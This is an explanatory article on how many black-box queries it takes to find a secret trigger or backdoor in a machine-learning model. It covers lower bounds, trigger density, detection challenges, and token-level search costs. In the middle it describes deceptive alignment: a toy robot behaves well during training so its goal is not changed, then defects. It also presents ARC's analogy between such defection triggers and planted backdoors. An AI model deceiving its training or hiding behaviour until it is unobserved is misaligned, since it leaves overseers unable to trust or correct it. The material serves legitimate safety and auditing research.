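# How many queries it takes to find a secret trigger in a black-box model

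## What is a secret trigger, and what can a black-box tester do?

A secret trigger is an input, or a feature of an input, that is unknown to a machine-learning model's testers and switches the model from its ordinary behaviour to a hidden one. If someone plants the trigger deliberately, for instance by adding altered examples to the training data, security researchers call it a backdoor or a trojan. A tester with black-box access can only send the model inputs and read its outputs. Finding the trigger is then like guessing a key, where the number of guesses grows exponentially with the key's length.

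*Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) examines Gaperon-8B, a language model with a harmless backdoor from its first stage of training. A Latin phrase of nine tokens (words or pieces of words) makes the model switch from English to French. IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence community, ran a programme called TrojAI to find malicious backdoors. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) describes backdoors that stay dormant through normal testing. One example is an intrusion detector trained on poisoned data, which lets an attacker through whenever a hidden pattern appears in the traffic.

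### The model as a lock

A lock with a four-digit PIN has 10,000 possible PINs, from 0000 to 9999, and one of them opens it. The tester has the keypad and no other information.

*Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation* (Srivastava, 2026) represents a model as a function f: X → Y from a set of possible inputs X to a set of possible outputs Y. For the lock, X contains the 10,000 numbers and Y contains the two outcomes, "open" and "closed". The trigger set S contains the inputs in X that produce the hidden behaviour. The lock has only one such input, so it is a point function, which returns 1 on exactly one input and 0 on all others.

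Trigger sets can be much larger than that. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) describes a hypothetical bank that pays an outside company to train a classifier for loan applications. The company builds in a backdoor that lets it turn any refusal into an approval by changing a few bits of the customer's profile, such as the last digits of the requested amount. Very many applications could carry the right change, but an honest customer would almost never submit one by accident.

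So the number of inputs in S matters less than the trigger density ε, the probability that an input drawn from a stated distribution lies in S. The same trigger can be rare under one distribution and common under another. For example, the density of a four-digit PIN is 1 in 10,000 when a stranger types random four-digit numbers, but close to 1 when the owner types.

Srivastava builds his analysis on this gap, writing ε for the density during evaluation and δ for the density in deployment. One of his illustrations is a self-driving car whose test data contain very little snow and whose buyer lives where it snows constantly. Let ℓ₁ be the average loss on trigger inputs, ℓ₀ the average loss on all others, and p the share of trigger inputs in deployment. The deployment risk is then

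R = p·ℓ₁ + (1 − p)·ℓ₀.

Suppose the car fails on half of its snowy trips and on no others. If it snows on one test trip in a thousand, the car fails on 0.05% of test trips. For a driver who meets snow on nine trips out of ten, it fails on 45% of trips.

Snow is not deliberately hidden, though, so a tester who thinks of it can test in it, and the density is much higher under the new test distribution. The PIN stays rare under every distribution that a person without the secret would have reason to try, which is why such a trigger takes many queries to find.

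### Queries, answers and access

A query is one input sent to the model together with the output it returns. The transcript is the full list of a tester's queries, and under black-box access it is the only evidence the tester has about the model's behaviour.

Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, distinguish several wider forms of access. With white-box access, a tester has full access to the system and can inspect its weights (the numbers set during training) and its internal activations on each input, or train it further. Grey-box access covers a limited part of the system's internals. Outside-the-box access covers material outside the model, such as training data, code and the developer's own test results. In the case of the lock, a tester with white-box access could unscrew the casing and look for the stored number, while one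 with outside-the-box access could read the locksmith's order book.

Most outside testers can only send a model inputs and read its outputs. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) describes this black-box access as typical of most current third-party evaluations. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) points out that sampling alone cannot cover the vast input space efficiently, so the results depend on which techniques the evaluator uses. Casper and colleagues similarly object that testers who cannot try everything fall back on rules of thumb for choosing "relevant" inputs, and a backdoor is the sort of failure that lies outside the usual choices.

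How much a tester learns from a query depends on what the answer contains. The least informative kind of answer is binary feedback, where the tester learns only whether the trigger fired. The keypad gives binary feedback because the door either opens or stays shut. If the PIN is 4821, entering 4820 gives the same result as entering 9153, even though only the last digit of 4820 is wrong.

A label such as "approve" or "refuse" is harder to interpret than the keypad's response, because an approved loan is evidence of a backdoor only to someone who knows that an honest classifier would have refused it. Binary feedback therefore favours the tester by assuming that they recognise the hidden behaviour on sight. Srivastava explicitly makes a comparable assumption, which he later relaxes, that the outputs of the safe and unsafe models never overlap on trigger inputs. He also requires the two models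 to behave identically outside the trigger set. This second condition hurts the tester most, because queries that miss the trigger then give no help in telling the two models apart.

Probabilities can give the tester more information than the decision alone. If the classifier reports "refuse, 91%", and that falls to 88% when one digit of the application changes, the tester may have a direction to search in. A combination lock would give similar help if it had a lamp that glowed a little brighter with each correct digit. Strictly, this tester has more than black-box access, since Casper and colleagues count sampling probabilities as grey-box information.

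Unlike a keypad, a language model returns whole paragraphs. The Alignment Research Center's post *Backdoors as an analogy for deceptive alignment* handles this difference by reading the model one bit at a time and perhaps ignoring unimportant bits, such as differences in phrasing. The group, which works on the theory of keeping AI systems to their intended goals, does not think this simplification fundamentally changes how to interpret its results.

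Testers also differ in how they choose their inputs. A passive tester draws them from a fixed distribution. The bank does this when it checks the loan classifier on a sample of held-out customer records, and Goldwasser and colleagues grant that this check works well for accuracy. It fails for behaviour on specific inputs that are rare among customers. An adaptive tester chooses each query based on the transcript so far, and can invent applications instead of using customer records.

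Adaptivity gives a tester only a small advantage at the keypad. An adaptive tester can avoid the repeats that a passive tester typing random numbers will eventually make. But after 300 failures, the adaptive tester has only ruled out 300 numbers and has learned nothing about which of the other 9,700 is right.

### Detecting, locating and recovering a trigger

Claims about "finding the backdoor" often conflate three tasks. Detection means deciding whether any trigger exists, location means finding an input that fires it, and recovery means identifying the exact trigger that someone planted.

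Suppose a shop has mixed its working locks with dummies that never open. Detection means telling a working lock from a dummy. A tester who has only the keypad can't prove that a lock works without opening it, so a positive detection also locates the number that opens it. To prove that a lock is a dummy, the tester must try all 10,000 numbers.

Detecting that a model has a secret trigger and finding that trigger are separate tasks, even for a tester who can see inside the model. The TrojAI teams worked on both. Weight analysis, as Reese and colleagues describe it, looks for statistical anomalies in a model's parameters without running any inputs, so it can flag a model without identifying the trigger. Trigger inversion works backward to the specific trigger. It takes far more computation, but the report calls it arguably the most successful approach in the programme's competitive rounds.

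Locating an input that works also doesn't always recover the intended trigger. A badly made lock might open for its owner's code, 4821, and also, because of a flaw, for 7305. Either code would serve a burglar, but the difference matters to an investigator who wants to know who tampered with the lock or whether a repair has removed the tampering.

*Trojan Detection in Large Language Models* (Maloyan, Verma and colleagues, 2024) describes the Trojan Detection Challenge of 2023, a public competition which measured that difference on language models. The organisers trained 1,000 triggers into a model, ten for each of 100 target texts. They gave entrants all the target texts and the triggers for 20 of them, and asked for the triggers for the other 80. One score measured whether a proposed trigger forced the model to produce the target. The other, called recall, measured how closely the proposals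 matched the planted triggers word for word. Both ran from 0 to 1.

The winning team scored 0.987 on forcing the target and 0.167 on recall. Random sentences in the style of the known triggers would have scored 0.14 to 0.17 on recall through accidental overlap, so the winners had in effect recovered none of the secret triggers. They had found many other inputs that forced the target, which Maloyan and colleagues call unintended triggers.

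The entrants knew the hidden output in advance, which a real tester usually does not. The main methods also used gradients, which show how a small change to the input would shift the output and require white-box access. The 0.987 result is therefore weak evidence that black-box testers in general would do well. However, Maloyan and colleagues report that simple black-box evolutionary searches, which mutate candidate inputs and keep the best, also made the models produce the target outputs fairly easily. The models in the competition were not point functions.

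A guard who sees each input as it arrives has a different job. When the owner types 4821, the guard only has to notice that this entry is the one that matters, without having to guess the number. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) treats finding the trigger and detecting when it fires as different problems. *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024) studies the guard's problem as a game in which the defender receives a model and one particular input.

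### From planted backdoors to deceptive alignment

An attacker can plant a secret trigger, but some AI safety researchers worry that one could also arise without an attacker. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2019) introduced the term "deceptive alignment" for a trained system that pursues its own goal and performs well on the training objective only to keep training from changing that goal.

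The paper's toy example is a robot on a three-by-three grid. Training rewards the robot for reaching corner A, but its own goal is to reach corner B as often as possible. It runs five times, and its parameters can change only after the first two runs. If it goes to B on the first run, training rewrites its goal, and it reaches B only once in total. If it goes to A on the first two runs, training leaves its goal unchanged, and it can go to B on the remaining three. A robot that plans over all five runs therefore looks perfectly trained until training ends, then switches from A to B, which the paper calls "defection".

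This can happen only if the system's goal extends across changes to its parameters, the system has some model of the objective that training selects it for, and it expects the threat of modification to go away at some point. The paper separates the question of whether these conditions are possible from whether they are likely.

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) turned this into a statement about inputs. It uses the term defection trigger for an input with clues that the system is no longer in training, on which a deceptively aligned model would stop behaving well. A robustly aligned model would keep behaving well on the same input. The two models act very similarly on typical training inputs and very differently on a few others, which is also how a clean model compares with a backdoored one. ARC sets out the correspondence in three rows:

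| Deceptive alignment | Backdoors |
|---|---|
| Robustly aligned model | Original model |
| Deceptively aligned model | Backdoored model |
| Defection trigger | Backdoor trigger |

Hilton (2024) gives the practical motive in a short talk on this work, *Backdoors as an Analogy for Deceptive Alignment*. Current training methods, such as reinforcement learning from human feedback (which steers the model using people's ratings of its answers), are good at improving average behaviour on typical inputs. They give no comparable guarantee about the worst case, and a behaviour that appears on almost no typical input barely affects the average.

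ARC acknowledges a weakness in this correspondence, which is that no adversary plants a defection trigger. A deceptively aligned model would come out of ordinary training, so treating it as a backdoored model means treating the training process as if it were an attacker. Hilton calls this a worst-case assumption. An attacker with no constraints always wins, so a theorist has to impose some constraint to get a useful result, but any particular constraint may be unrealistic for training. Christiano and colleagues assume the trigger is chosen at random, whereas a defection trigger would depend on the model's own reasoning about its situation.

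Ordinary training does leave trigger-like features in models. Reese and colleagues report "natural" trojans, unplanned vulnerabilities that come from shortcuts in the training data, such as a link between cows and grassy backgrounds. This is some evidence that a trigger can arise without an attacker, but only weak evidence that a rare one can, because grassy backgrounds are common. An attacker can choose a long random string because testers won't type it by chance, but there is no evident reason for training to produce a trigger that is so hard to find. The number of queries needed to guess a password therefore applies to deceptive alignment only if the clues that set off a defection are just as hard for a tester to produce.

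## Why does finding one secret input take exponentially many queries?

For a trigger that works like a password, a short calculation gives the exact number of queries the search takes. Suppose every input is a string of n bits, so there are N = 2ⁿ inputs. The model is a point function with one secret input, a. The tester knows all of this except the value of a, and gets binary feedback from each query.

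The number of queries needed is proportional to N, the number of possible triggers. Each extra bit in the trigger doubles N, so the number of queries grows exponentially with the trigger's length. A 10-bit trigger is one of 1,024 strings, a 20-bit trigger is one of about a million, and a 128-bit trigger is one of about 3.4 × 10³⁸. The arguments also work when N is not a power of two, so we can check each result against the four-digit PIN, where N = 10,000.

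### Crossing off candidates one at a time

Each failed entry at the keypad rules out one candidate for the PIN and reveals nothing about the others. If a tester could ask yes-or-no questions that halved the remaining range, starting with whether the PIN was below 5,000, they would find it after at most 14 questions. But the keypad only lets them check one number at a time, and that number is nearly always wrong.

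Angluin (1988), in *Queries and Concept Learning*, proves that every strategy needs exponentially many queries in the worst case. She studied how many queries a learner needs to identify an unknown set, and one of her examples is a set that contains a single n-bit string. She uses an adversary argument, which imagines an opponent who gives the least helpful answers that are still consistent with one another.

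For the PIN, the opponent keeps a list of all 10,000 numbers instead of choosing one in advance. As long as at least two numbers are left, the opponent answers "closed" to each entry and crosses it off. Every number still on the list is therefore consistent with every answer so far. After 9,998 different entries, two numbers remain, and a tester who names one of them could be wrong. The 9,999th entry leaves a single candidate. A tester who must always name the right trigger therefore needs N − 1 queries in the worst case, and trying every input but one is always enough.

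The argument also holds for a real lock, whose PIN cannot change during the test. If the tester's strategy uses no randomness, each query depends only on the earlier answers. A real lock whose PIN was the last number left on the opponent's list would therefore have produced the same queries and answers. So for every such strategy, some fixed PIN takes 9,999 queries to identify.

Opening the door can take one more query than identifying the PIN. After 9,999 failed attempts, the tester knows the one remaining number is correct but still has to enter it to open the door.

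The worst case is also N queries when the tester does not know whether a trigger exists. After 9,999 PINs have failed, the lock could be a dummy or could open with the last PIN, so the tester must try the 10,000th to find out.

These are worst cases, and a tester who tries the numbers in random order will usually finish sooner. The PIN is equally likely to come first, second or last in a shuffled list, so the expected number of entries needed to hit it is

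(1 + 2 + … + N) / N = (N + 1)/2.

For the PIN this is 5,000.5. The average is the same for every PIN, so an owner who knows the tester will shuffle gains nothing by choosing one number over another. Droste, Jansen and Wegener (2003), in *Upper and Lower Bounds for Randomized Search Heuristics in Black-Box Optimization*, derive the same average for what their field calls the needle-in-a-haystack problem. They compare it with purely random search, which keeps no record of earlier attempts and needs N queries on average, so keeping a record roughly halves the expected number of queries.

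### Adaptive and randomised testers

Adaptivity cannot improve on that figure. Droste and colleagues represent a non-random adaptive strategy as a decision tree, where each node is a query and each possible answer leads to a different next query. With a point function, the answer 1 ends the search, so the tester only makes another query after the answer 0. The tree therefore has only one branch that continues, and the tester could write down the whole sequence of queries beforehand, like a list of numbers to try on the keypad.

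Randomised testers need a separate argument, because the imaginary opponent reacts to each query, while a real owner sets the PIN before the tester makes any random choices. The usual tool is Yao's principle, which Andrew Yao published in 1977. For any probability distribution over the possible triggers, there is a lowest average number of queries that a non-random tester can achieve. Every randomised tester needs at least that many queries in expectation on some trigger.

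The proof treats a randomised tester as someone who draws a non-random plan T by lot and then follows it. Let c(T, a) be the number of queries that plan T takes to hit trigger a. Write E_T for the average over the tester's lottery and E_a for the average over triggers. Then

max over a of E_T[c(T, a)] ≥ E_a E_T[c(T, a)] = E_T E_a[c(T, a)] ≥ min over T of E_a[c(T, a)].

The first inequality holds because the worst trigger takes at least as many queries to find as the average one. The equality only swaps the order of the two averages. The last inequality holds because an average over plans cannot be lower than the number of queries the best plan needs.

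To apply this to the lock, suppose all 10,000 PINs are equally likely. A list that contains every number once finds one PIN on the first entry, another on the second, and so on, so it takes 5,000.5 entries on average, whatever its order. A list with repeats does worse. Every randomised tester therefore needs at least 5,000.5 entries on average for at least one PIN. The shuffled list averages 5,000.5 for every PIN, so no strategy can guarantee a lower average across all PINs.

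### Testers who stop early

Nobody can send 2¹²⁸ queries, so the tester stops after some number q. The chance of having found a uniformly random trigger by then is at most q/N.

To see why, suppose the tester never repeats an input. The first query misses with probability (N − 1)/N. If it does, N − 1 equally likely candidates remain, and the second query misses with probability (N − 2)/(N − 1). The chance that all q queries miss is the product

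(N − 1)/N × (N − 2)/(N − 1) × … × (N − q)/(N − q + 1) = (N − q)/N,

because each numerator cancels the next denominator. The chance of at least one hit is therefore exactly q/N, and repeats can only lower it. The result also covers randomised testers, since each of them is a mixture of plans with this same limit.

After 300 entries, the tester has had a 3% chance of opening the lock. If they all fail, the next entry has a 1 in 9,700 chance of working, up from 1 in 10,000 for the first, but reaching an even chance overall takes 5,000 entries. For a random 128-bit trigger, a tester who sent a billion queries a second for a year would have about one chance in 10²² of finding it. The q/N limit assumes that all triggers are equally likely. If a person chose the lock's code, a tester who tries birthdays first will often do better.

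The tester can't detect a trigger from the misses, because a triggered model's transcript looks the same as a clean model's until a query hits the trigger. If the tester runs the same strategy, with the same coin tosses, on a dummy and on a working lock with a random PIN, the two transcripts are identical unless one of the q numbers opens the working lock. The probability that they differ is therefore at most q/N.

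It follows that whatever conclusion the tester draws from a transcript, the probability of drawing it can differ between the two locks by at most q/N. Statisticians call the largest such difference the total variation distance. Suppose someone hands the tester a dummy or a working lock on the toss of a coin. After q entries the tester can tell which it is with probability at most

1/2 + q/(2N).

For 300 entries on the PIN lock, that is 51.5%. The obvious strategy of saying "working" if the door opens and "dummy" otherwise achieves exactly this, so no other way of interpreting the transcript can do better.

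Srivastava extends the argument to models with many trigger inputs. In his construction, each input gets a random number between 0 and 1 and is a trigger if its number is below ε. Each new query finds a trigger with probability ε, however the tester chose it, so the probability of finding at least one in m queries is at most mε. With ε = 1/10,000 and 300 queries, this bound is again 3%.

His proof requires the random numbers for any m different inputs to be mutually independent. Pairwise independence is not enough, because an adaptive tester can base its next query on several earlier answers together. A polynomial with m random coefficients generates such mutually independent numbers, so a fairly short formula can define a trigger set against which adaptivity does not help.

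### Models that do more than return 0

A language model does not return 0 on every ordinary prompt, but the bound still holds if the tester could already predict the ordinary answers, or at least if those answers would be the same whichever trigger the model had.

In the trap problem, an example from Droste and colleagues, each input is a string of n bits, and the model returns the number of 1s in it, except on the secret string, where it returns 2n. The tester now sees many different outputs instead of a row of zeros. But the tester could count the 1s in a string without querying the model, so these outputs give no clue to the secret. The expected number of queries is still (2ⁿ + 1)/2.

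Angluin proves a more general version, in which N is the number of candidate trigger sets rather than the number of inputs. Each candidate is a possible set of inputs on which the model answers "yes", and any two candidates have the same intersection. This common part is the model's ordinary behaviour, and the rest of each candidate is its own trigger set. A query in the common part eliminates no candidates, because the answer is the same for all of them. Any other query belongs to at most one candidate, so a "no" eliminates at most one. The opponent's strategy therefore works as before, and the tester needs N − 1 queries to identify the right candidate. If the ordinary answers varied with the trigger, the search could take far fewer queries.

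Hiding a trigger takes much less work than finding it. One of Angluin's examples is the finite automaton, a machine that reads a string one symbol at a time and moves between a fixed number of states. An automaton with n + 2 states can accept one string of length n and reject everything else. Hiding a 128-bit secret this way takes 130 states, but finding it takes about 3.4 × 10³⁸ queries in the worst case. Each additional bit adds one state and doubles the worst-case number of queries. Knowing that the hidden mechanism is small therefore does not make the trigger easy to find through queries.

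### Proving that a trigger exists, and proving that none does

Entering the correct PIN once proves that a lock works, but proving that it is a dummy takes all 10,000 entries. Already knowing the answer doesn't remove this difference. A locksmith who knows the PIN can convince a buyer by typing 4821, but one who knows that the lock is a dummy has no equally quick way to prove it.

The same asymmetry appears in optimisation. Droste and colleagues point out that an exact algorithm may find the best solution on its first step and then need exponential time to prove that nothing better exists. They therefore count a search method's queries only until it first finds the optimum. Their figure of (N + 1)/2 applies to finding a trigger that exists, not to certifying that a model has none.

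Misses do count as evidence of absence, but the evidence builds up slowly. Suppose the tester starts with even odds that the lock is a working one. A dummy always produces q misses in q entries, while a working lock does so with probability (N − q)/N. By Bayes' rule, the probability that the lock works is then

(N − q)/(2N − q).

Suppose a tester starts with a 50% probability that a model has a trigger, and that any trigger is equally likely to be each of 10,000 inputs. After 300 misses, the probability falls to 49.2%. It falls to one in three after 5,000 misses and 1 in 10,001 after 9,999. One step in Srivastava's proof treats the odds as still even after a run of misses, which is a close approximation when the queries cover a tiny share of the candidates. Any practical number of queries covers a tiny share of the possible 128-bit triggers, so even a billion misses should leave the tester's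 estimate almost unchanged.

### Easy to learn, hard to find

Point functions are about as easy to learn as functions can be, judged by their Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension, a standard measure in learning theory. The VC dimension of a class of functions is the size of the largest set of inputs that the class shatters. A class shatters a set of inputs if, for every way of labelling those inputs with 0s and 1s, some function in the class produces exactly those labels.

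Point functions shatter any single input. For example, the lock whose PIN is 4821 labels 4821 with a 1, and any other lock labels it with a 0. They cannot shatter two inputs, because no lock with one PIN opens for both 4821 and 7305. Their VC dimension is therefore 1, whether there are ten thousand functions or 2¹²⁸. When the VC dimension is low, a learner needs few random examples to learn a function approximately.

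Probably approximately correct (PAC) learning, which Leslie Valiant introduced in 1984, is consistent with the exponential bound because the learner only has to be approximately correct. The learner sees random examples from a fixed distribution, each with its correct label. It succeeds if, with high probability, it outputs a function that is wrong on only a small share of inputs from the same distribution.

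For point functions, it is enough to output the trigger if it appears among the examples and "always 0" otherwise. Let τ be the largest acceptable share of errors. If the trigger has probability τ or less, "always 0" is accurate enough. If its probability is higher, the chance that m examples all miss it is at most (1 − τ)^m. With τ at 1%, 300 examples bring that chance below 5%, whether the trigger is a 4-digit PIN or a 128-bit key.

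Angluin considers a slightly stricter version in which the learner must output a point function, so it cannot answer "always 0". If no example is positive, her learner names any string not among them. The number of examples it uses grows in proportion to the trigger's length, n. Naming the exact string under the same conditions can take 2ⁿ − 1 queries.

The learner that always outputs 0 has learned nothing about the trigger. Its prediction that the door stays shut is still right for 99.99% of random four-digit numbers, and even more often for longer triggers. The bank measured this kind of accuracy when it checked its loan classifier on held-out customer records. The guarantee also holds only for the distribution that supplied the examples. The same prediction is wrong almost every time for the owner, who types 4821 every evening.

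Angluin calls a query like a keypad entry a membership query, because the learner asks whether one input belongs to the unknown set. She compares it with several more powerful kinds. In an equivalence query, the learner proposes a complete description of the set and receives either a "yes" or a counterexample, an input that the description gets wrong. A tester who could make equivalence queries about a lock would propose "this lock never opens". If the lock works, the only counterexample is its PIN, so one query would find it.

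This shortcut depends on the learner being free to propose "never opens". Angluin mostly restricts proposals to the class under study, so here the learner may only propose particular PINs. If the learner proposes "the PIN is 4820", the opponent can reply "no" and give 4820 itself as the counterexample, because the proposal wrongly predicts that 4820 will open the door. This eliminates only one candidate, as an ordinary guess would, so the N − 1 bound still holds. When Angluin lifts the restriction, the learner can identify any of N possible sets in about log₂ N questions by always proposing what most of the remaining candidates predict for each input. For point functions, this majority prediction is "always 0", so the first question is enough.

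A black-box tester can't put an equivalence query to a model, because the model only returns an output for one input at a time. To answer "does this model ever misbehave?" with a counterexample, someone would have to know the trigger already or search for it. As a practical substitute, Angluin suggests checking the proposed description against random examples and accepting it if none contradicts it. But the tester is then back to approximate learning, and the description "this lock never opens" will nearly always pass the check, whether or not some combination opens the lock.

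### Unlimited computing power and quantum queries

All of these bounds count only queries, so they hold no matter how long the tester computes between queries. They therefore need no cryptography and no unproven assumption about which problems are hard for computers. Even if the lock stored its PIN unencrypted, a tester who could only use the keypad would be no better off.

Droste and colleagues show that the number of queries a problem needs can differ greatly from the amount of computation it needs. Take the problem of finding the largest clique in a network, where a clique is a group of points that are all directly connected to one another. No one knows a fast algorithm for this in general. Suppose, though, that a black box accepts any group of points and returns its size if it is a clique and 0 if it isn't. For a network of 100 points, a tester can ask about each of the 4,950 pairs, reconstruct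 the whole network from the answers, work out the largest clique offline, which may take enormous computation, and submit it as query 4,951. The needle in a haystack is the reverse case. Anyone who can read the description of the function sees the secret input at once, but a tester who can only send queries needs as many as any search problem of that size can require.

Quantum computers offer a limited way around the bound. *A fast quantum mechanical algorithm for database search* (Grover, 1996) describes a method that finds one item among N in about √N steps. It starts with equal amplitudes on all inputs, where an amplitude is a number whose squared size gives the probability of an outcome. Each step reverses the sign of the trigger's amplitude and then reflects every amplitude about the average, which makes the trigger's amplitude a little larger. For the PIN, at most 141 steps give an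 even chance of success, compared with 5,000 ordinary queries. *Strengths and Weaknesses of Quantum Computing* (Bennett, Bernstein and colleagues, 1996) proves that no quantum method can improve on this by more than a constant factor. It puts the chance of success after k queries at about 4k²/N while k is small, compared with k/N for an ordinary tester. A 128-bit trigger would still take around 2⁶⁴ steps, or 1.8 × 10¹⁹. The method also requires querying the model on a superposition of many inputs, without any measurement along the way, which an interface that accepts and returns ordinary text does not allow.

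## How many queries do triggers of different kinds cost?

Of all triggers of a given length, a single random secret takes the most queries to find. Others take fewer because several inputs fire them or because a person would guess them early.

### More than one trigger

Suppose the keypad at a shared entrance opens for nine codes, one for each tenant. A tester who tries the 10,000 possible codes in random order, without repeats, will on average find a working code sooner than if only one code opened the door.

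Let K be the number of triggers among N inputs. In the shuffled list, the triggers divide the other N − K inputs into K + 1 stretches: one before the first trigger, one after the last, and one between each trigger and the next. The order is random, so every stretch has the same average length, (N − K)/(K + 1). The tester works through the first stretch and then hits a trigger, which takes an expected

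(N − K)/(K + 1) + 1 = (N + 1)/(K + 1) queries.

Testing N inputs in random order, without repeats, takes (N + 1)/(K + 1) queries on average to find one of K triggers. For a single four-digit PIN, that is 10,001/2, or 5,000.5 queries. With nine working codes it is 10,001/10, or 1,000.1, so nine times as many codes make the search only five times shorter. If every set of K inputs is equally likely to be the trigger set, every order of testing without repeats has this same average. By Yao's principle, no randomised tester can guarantee a lower one.

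When K is large, the result is close to N/K, which is 1/ε for a tester who draws inputs uniformly. For a given ε, the length of the input then hardly matters. A tester needs about 99 tries on average if 1% of four-digit numbers open a lock, and about 100 if 1% of all 128-bit strings fire a trigger.

### Random tests and trigger density

Most test sets are samples from some distribution, so the useful formula is one for random draws. If each draw hits the trigger set with probability ε, independently of the others, then m draws all miss with probability (1 − ε)^m. Let η be the chance of missing the trigger that the tester is willing to accept. Because 1 − ε is never more than e^(−ε), the chance of m misses is at most e^(−mε), and this is no more than η if

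m ≥ ln(1/η)/ε.

For a trigger density of 0.001 and a 95% chance of a hit, ln(20)/0.001 rounds up to 2,996 queries. Srivastava gives this figure and states that detection "requires" that many queries, but his proof only shows that they suffice. The exact threshold comes from solving (1 − ε)^m = η directly:

m = ln(η)/ln(1 − ε).

This rounds up to 2,995, one query fewer than the simpler formula gives. For a 99% chance, the simpler formula gives 4,606 and the exact one gives 4,603. The difference is proportionally larger for common triggers. If half of all inputs fire the trigger, the simpler formula gives six queries for a 95% chance, when five are enough.

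Finding the trigger takes 1/ε random draws on average, or 1,000 in this example. A tester who stops after 1,000 draws has a 37% chance of missing it.

The formula assumes that queries are independent. Small variations on one prompt are not, so someone who sends 2,996 of them may miss a trigger of density 0.001 every time. The formula also assumes that the hidden behaviour appears whenever the trigger is present. If the model misbehaves in only one of every ten answers to trigger inputs, a random query exposes the behaviour with probability ε/10, and at a density of 0.001 the tester needs about 30,000 queries for the same 95% chance.

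### Estimating deployment risk from clean tests

Sometimes the tester has to report a number, the model's expected loss in deployment, instead of a trigger. Srivastava proves a lower bound on how wrong that number can be for a passive tester:

worst-case expected error ≥ (δL/4)(1 − ε)^m.

Here m is the number of test inputs, and ε and δ are again the trigger densities in testing and in deployment. L is the gap in average loss between trigger inputs and all others, with losses on a scale from 0 to 1. The result comes from a single-author preprint, but the argument is short enough to check by hand.

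Suppose a fair coin toss decides whether the tester gets a safe model or an unsafe one. The deployment risks of the two models differ by at least δL, so an estimate on the wrong side of their midpoint is off by at least δL/2. With probability (1 − ε)^m, no test input hits the trigger and the tester can only guess, so the estimate is on the wrong side with probability at least (1 − ε)^m/2. The expected error is therefore at least (1 − ε)^m · δL/4.

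A trigger might fire on one test input in a million (ε = 10⁻⁶) and on every deployment input (δ = 1), with the worst possible loss each time (L = 1). After 100,000 tests, (1 − ε)^m is 0.905, and the bound is about 0.23. The tester's estimate of the risk, which lies between 0 and 1, is then off by at least about 0.23 on average for one of the two models.

The true error is about twice as large. Suppose the safe model has a risk of 0 and the tester reports some number r whenever all the tests come back clean. On the safe model, the error is always r. On the unsafe model, all the tests come back clean with probability 0.905, and the error is then 1 − r. Any hit reveals the true risk of 1, so the error is 0. The larger of the two expected errors is smallest when they are equal, at r = 0.475. Reporting 0.5 without running any tests would give an error of 0.5, so 100,000 tests reduce the error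 by only 0.025. Three million tests would bring it down to about 0.05.

These errors are large because the trigger is much more common in deployment than in the tests. Srivastava's bound for adaptive testers, (εL/4)(1 − mε), is only about 2 × 10⁻⁷ with the same ε, m and L. He proves it with a random trigger set that is, on average, as rare in deployment as anywhere else, so the trigger adds very little to the average loss.

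### What each extra token costs

For a language model, trigger length is naturally measured in tokens. Suppose the vocabulary has 100,000 tokens and the trigger is a random sequence of k tokens that fires only when it is the whole prompt. There are then 100,000^k candidates. At 1,000 queries a second, trying them all takes 100 seconds for one token, about 116 days for two, and about 32,000 years for three. The average search takes half as long.

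| Tokens in the trigger | Candidates | Time to try them all |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10⁵ | 100 seconds |
| 2 | 10¹⁰ | 116 days |
| 3 | 10¹⁵ | about 31,700 years |
| 4 | 10²⁰ | about 3.2 billion years |

A tester can easily find a single-token trigger by brute force, and a patient tester can find a two-token trigger. Querying faster does little to extend the length of trigger a tester can find, because with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, each extra token multiplies the number of queries by 100,000. At a million queries a second, the three-token search would take 32 years and the four-token search about 3.2 million years. Each random token adds about 16.6 bits, so a trigger of eight random tokens is harder to guess than a 128-bit key.

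### Packing many candidates into one prompt

Some keypads have no "enter" key and open as soon as the last four digits pressed are correct. Typing 48213 on such a keypad tests both 4821 and 8213. A de Bruijn sequence is a string in which every possible code of a given length appears exactly once as a run of neighbouring digits. With one, a tester can try all 10,000 four-digit codes in 10,003 key presses instead of 40,000.

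A trigger that fires anywhere in a prompt has the same weakness. A 10,000-token prompt contains 9,998 overlapping three-token sequences, so one query tests almost 10,000 candidates at once. Finding a two-token trigger then takes about a million queries instead of 10¹⁰, or 17 minutes at 1,000 queries a second. Finding a three-token trigger drops to about 10¹¹ queries, or three years at the same rate.

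Packing candidates into long prompts cuts the number of queries by a factor of 10,000, but the number of tokens by only a factor of about three. Each token in a long prompt begins only one new three-token sequence, so covering all 10¹⁵ sequences takes about 10¹⁵ tokens, however the tester divides them into long prompts. Sending each candidate in its own three-token prompt takes 3 × 10¹⁵.

How much packing helps depends on what limits the tester. The gain is very large if the developer allows a fixed number of requests, but small if the limit is computing power or a price per token. The three-year figure assumes a service that reads 10 million tokens a second. At the original search's 3,000 tokens a second, the same search would still take more than 10,000 years. At an illustrative price of one dollar per million tokens, the two-token search costs $10,000 and the three-token search costs $1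 billion.

Once a packed prompt fires, the tester still has to find which sequence caused it. They can split the prompt in two, with a small overlap so that the cut doesn't break the trigger, and test which half still fires. Repeating this for about 14 rounds narrows 10,000 candidates to one.

Packing fails if the trigger has to stand alone or come at the start of the prompt. It may also fail if thousands of random tokens disrupt the model's answer so much that the tester can't recognise the hidden behaviour.

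### Triggers that someone might guess

A uniformly random trigger gives the tester no reason to try one candidate before another. Other triggers do, and the best strategy is then to guess in decreasing order of probability. If a less likely candidate comes before a more likely one on the tester's list, swapping them always lowers the expected number of guesses. With the candidates in the best order and pᵢ as the probability of the i-th, that number is

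1·p₁ + 2·p₂ + 3·p₃ + …

The chance of finding the trigger within q guesses is p₁ + p₂ + … + p_q. If all N candidates are equally likely, as with the random PIN, this is q/N.

Password strength is often described in bits of entropy, a measure of uncertainty that sums p·log₂(1/p) over all candidates, where p is each candidate's probability. If N triggers are equally likely, the entropy is log₂ N, so a random 128-bit string has 128 bits. When the probabilities are uneven, entropy can be a very poor guide to how many queries a search needs.

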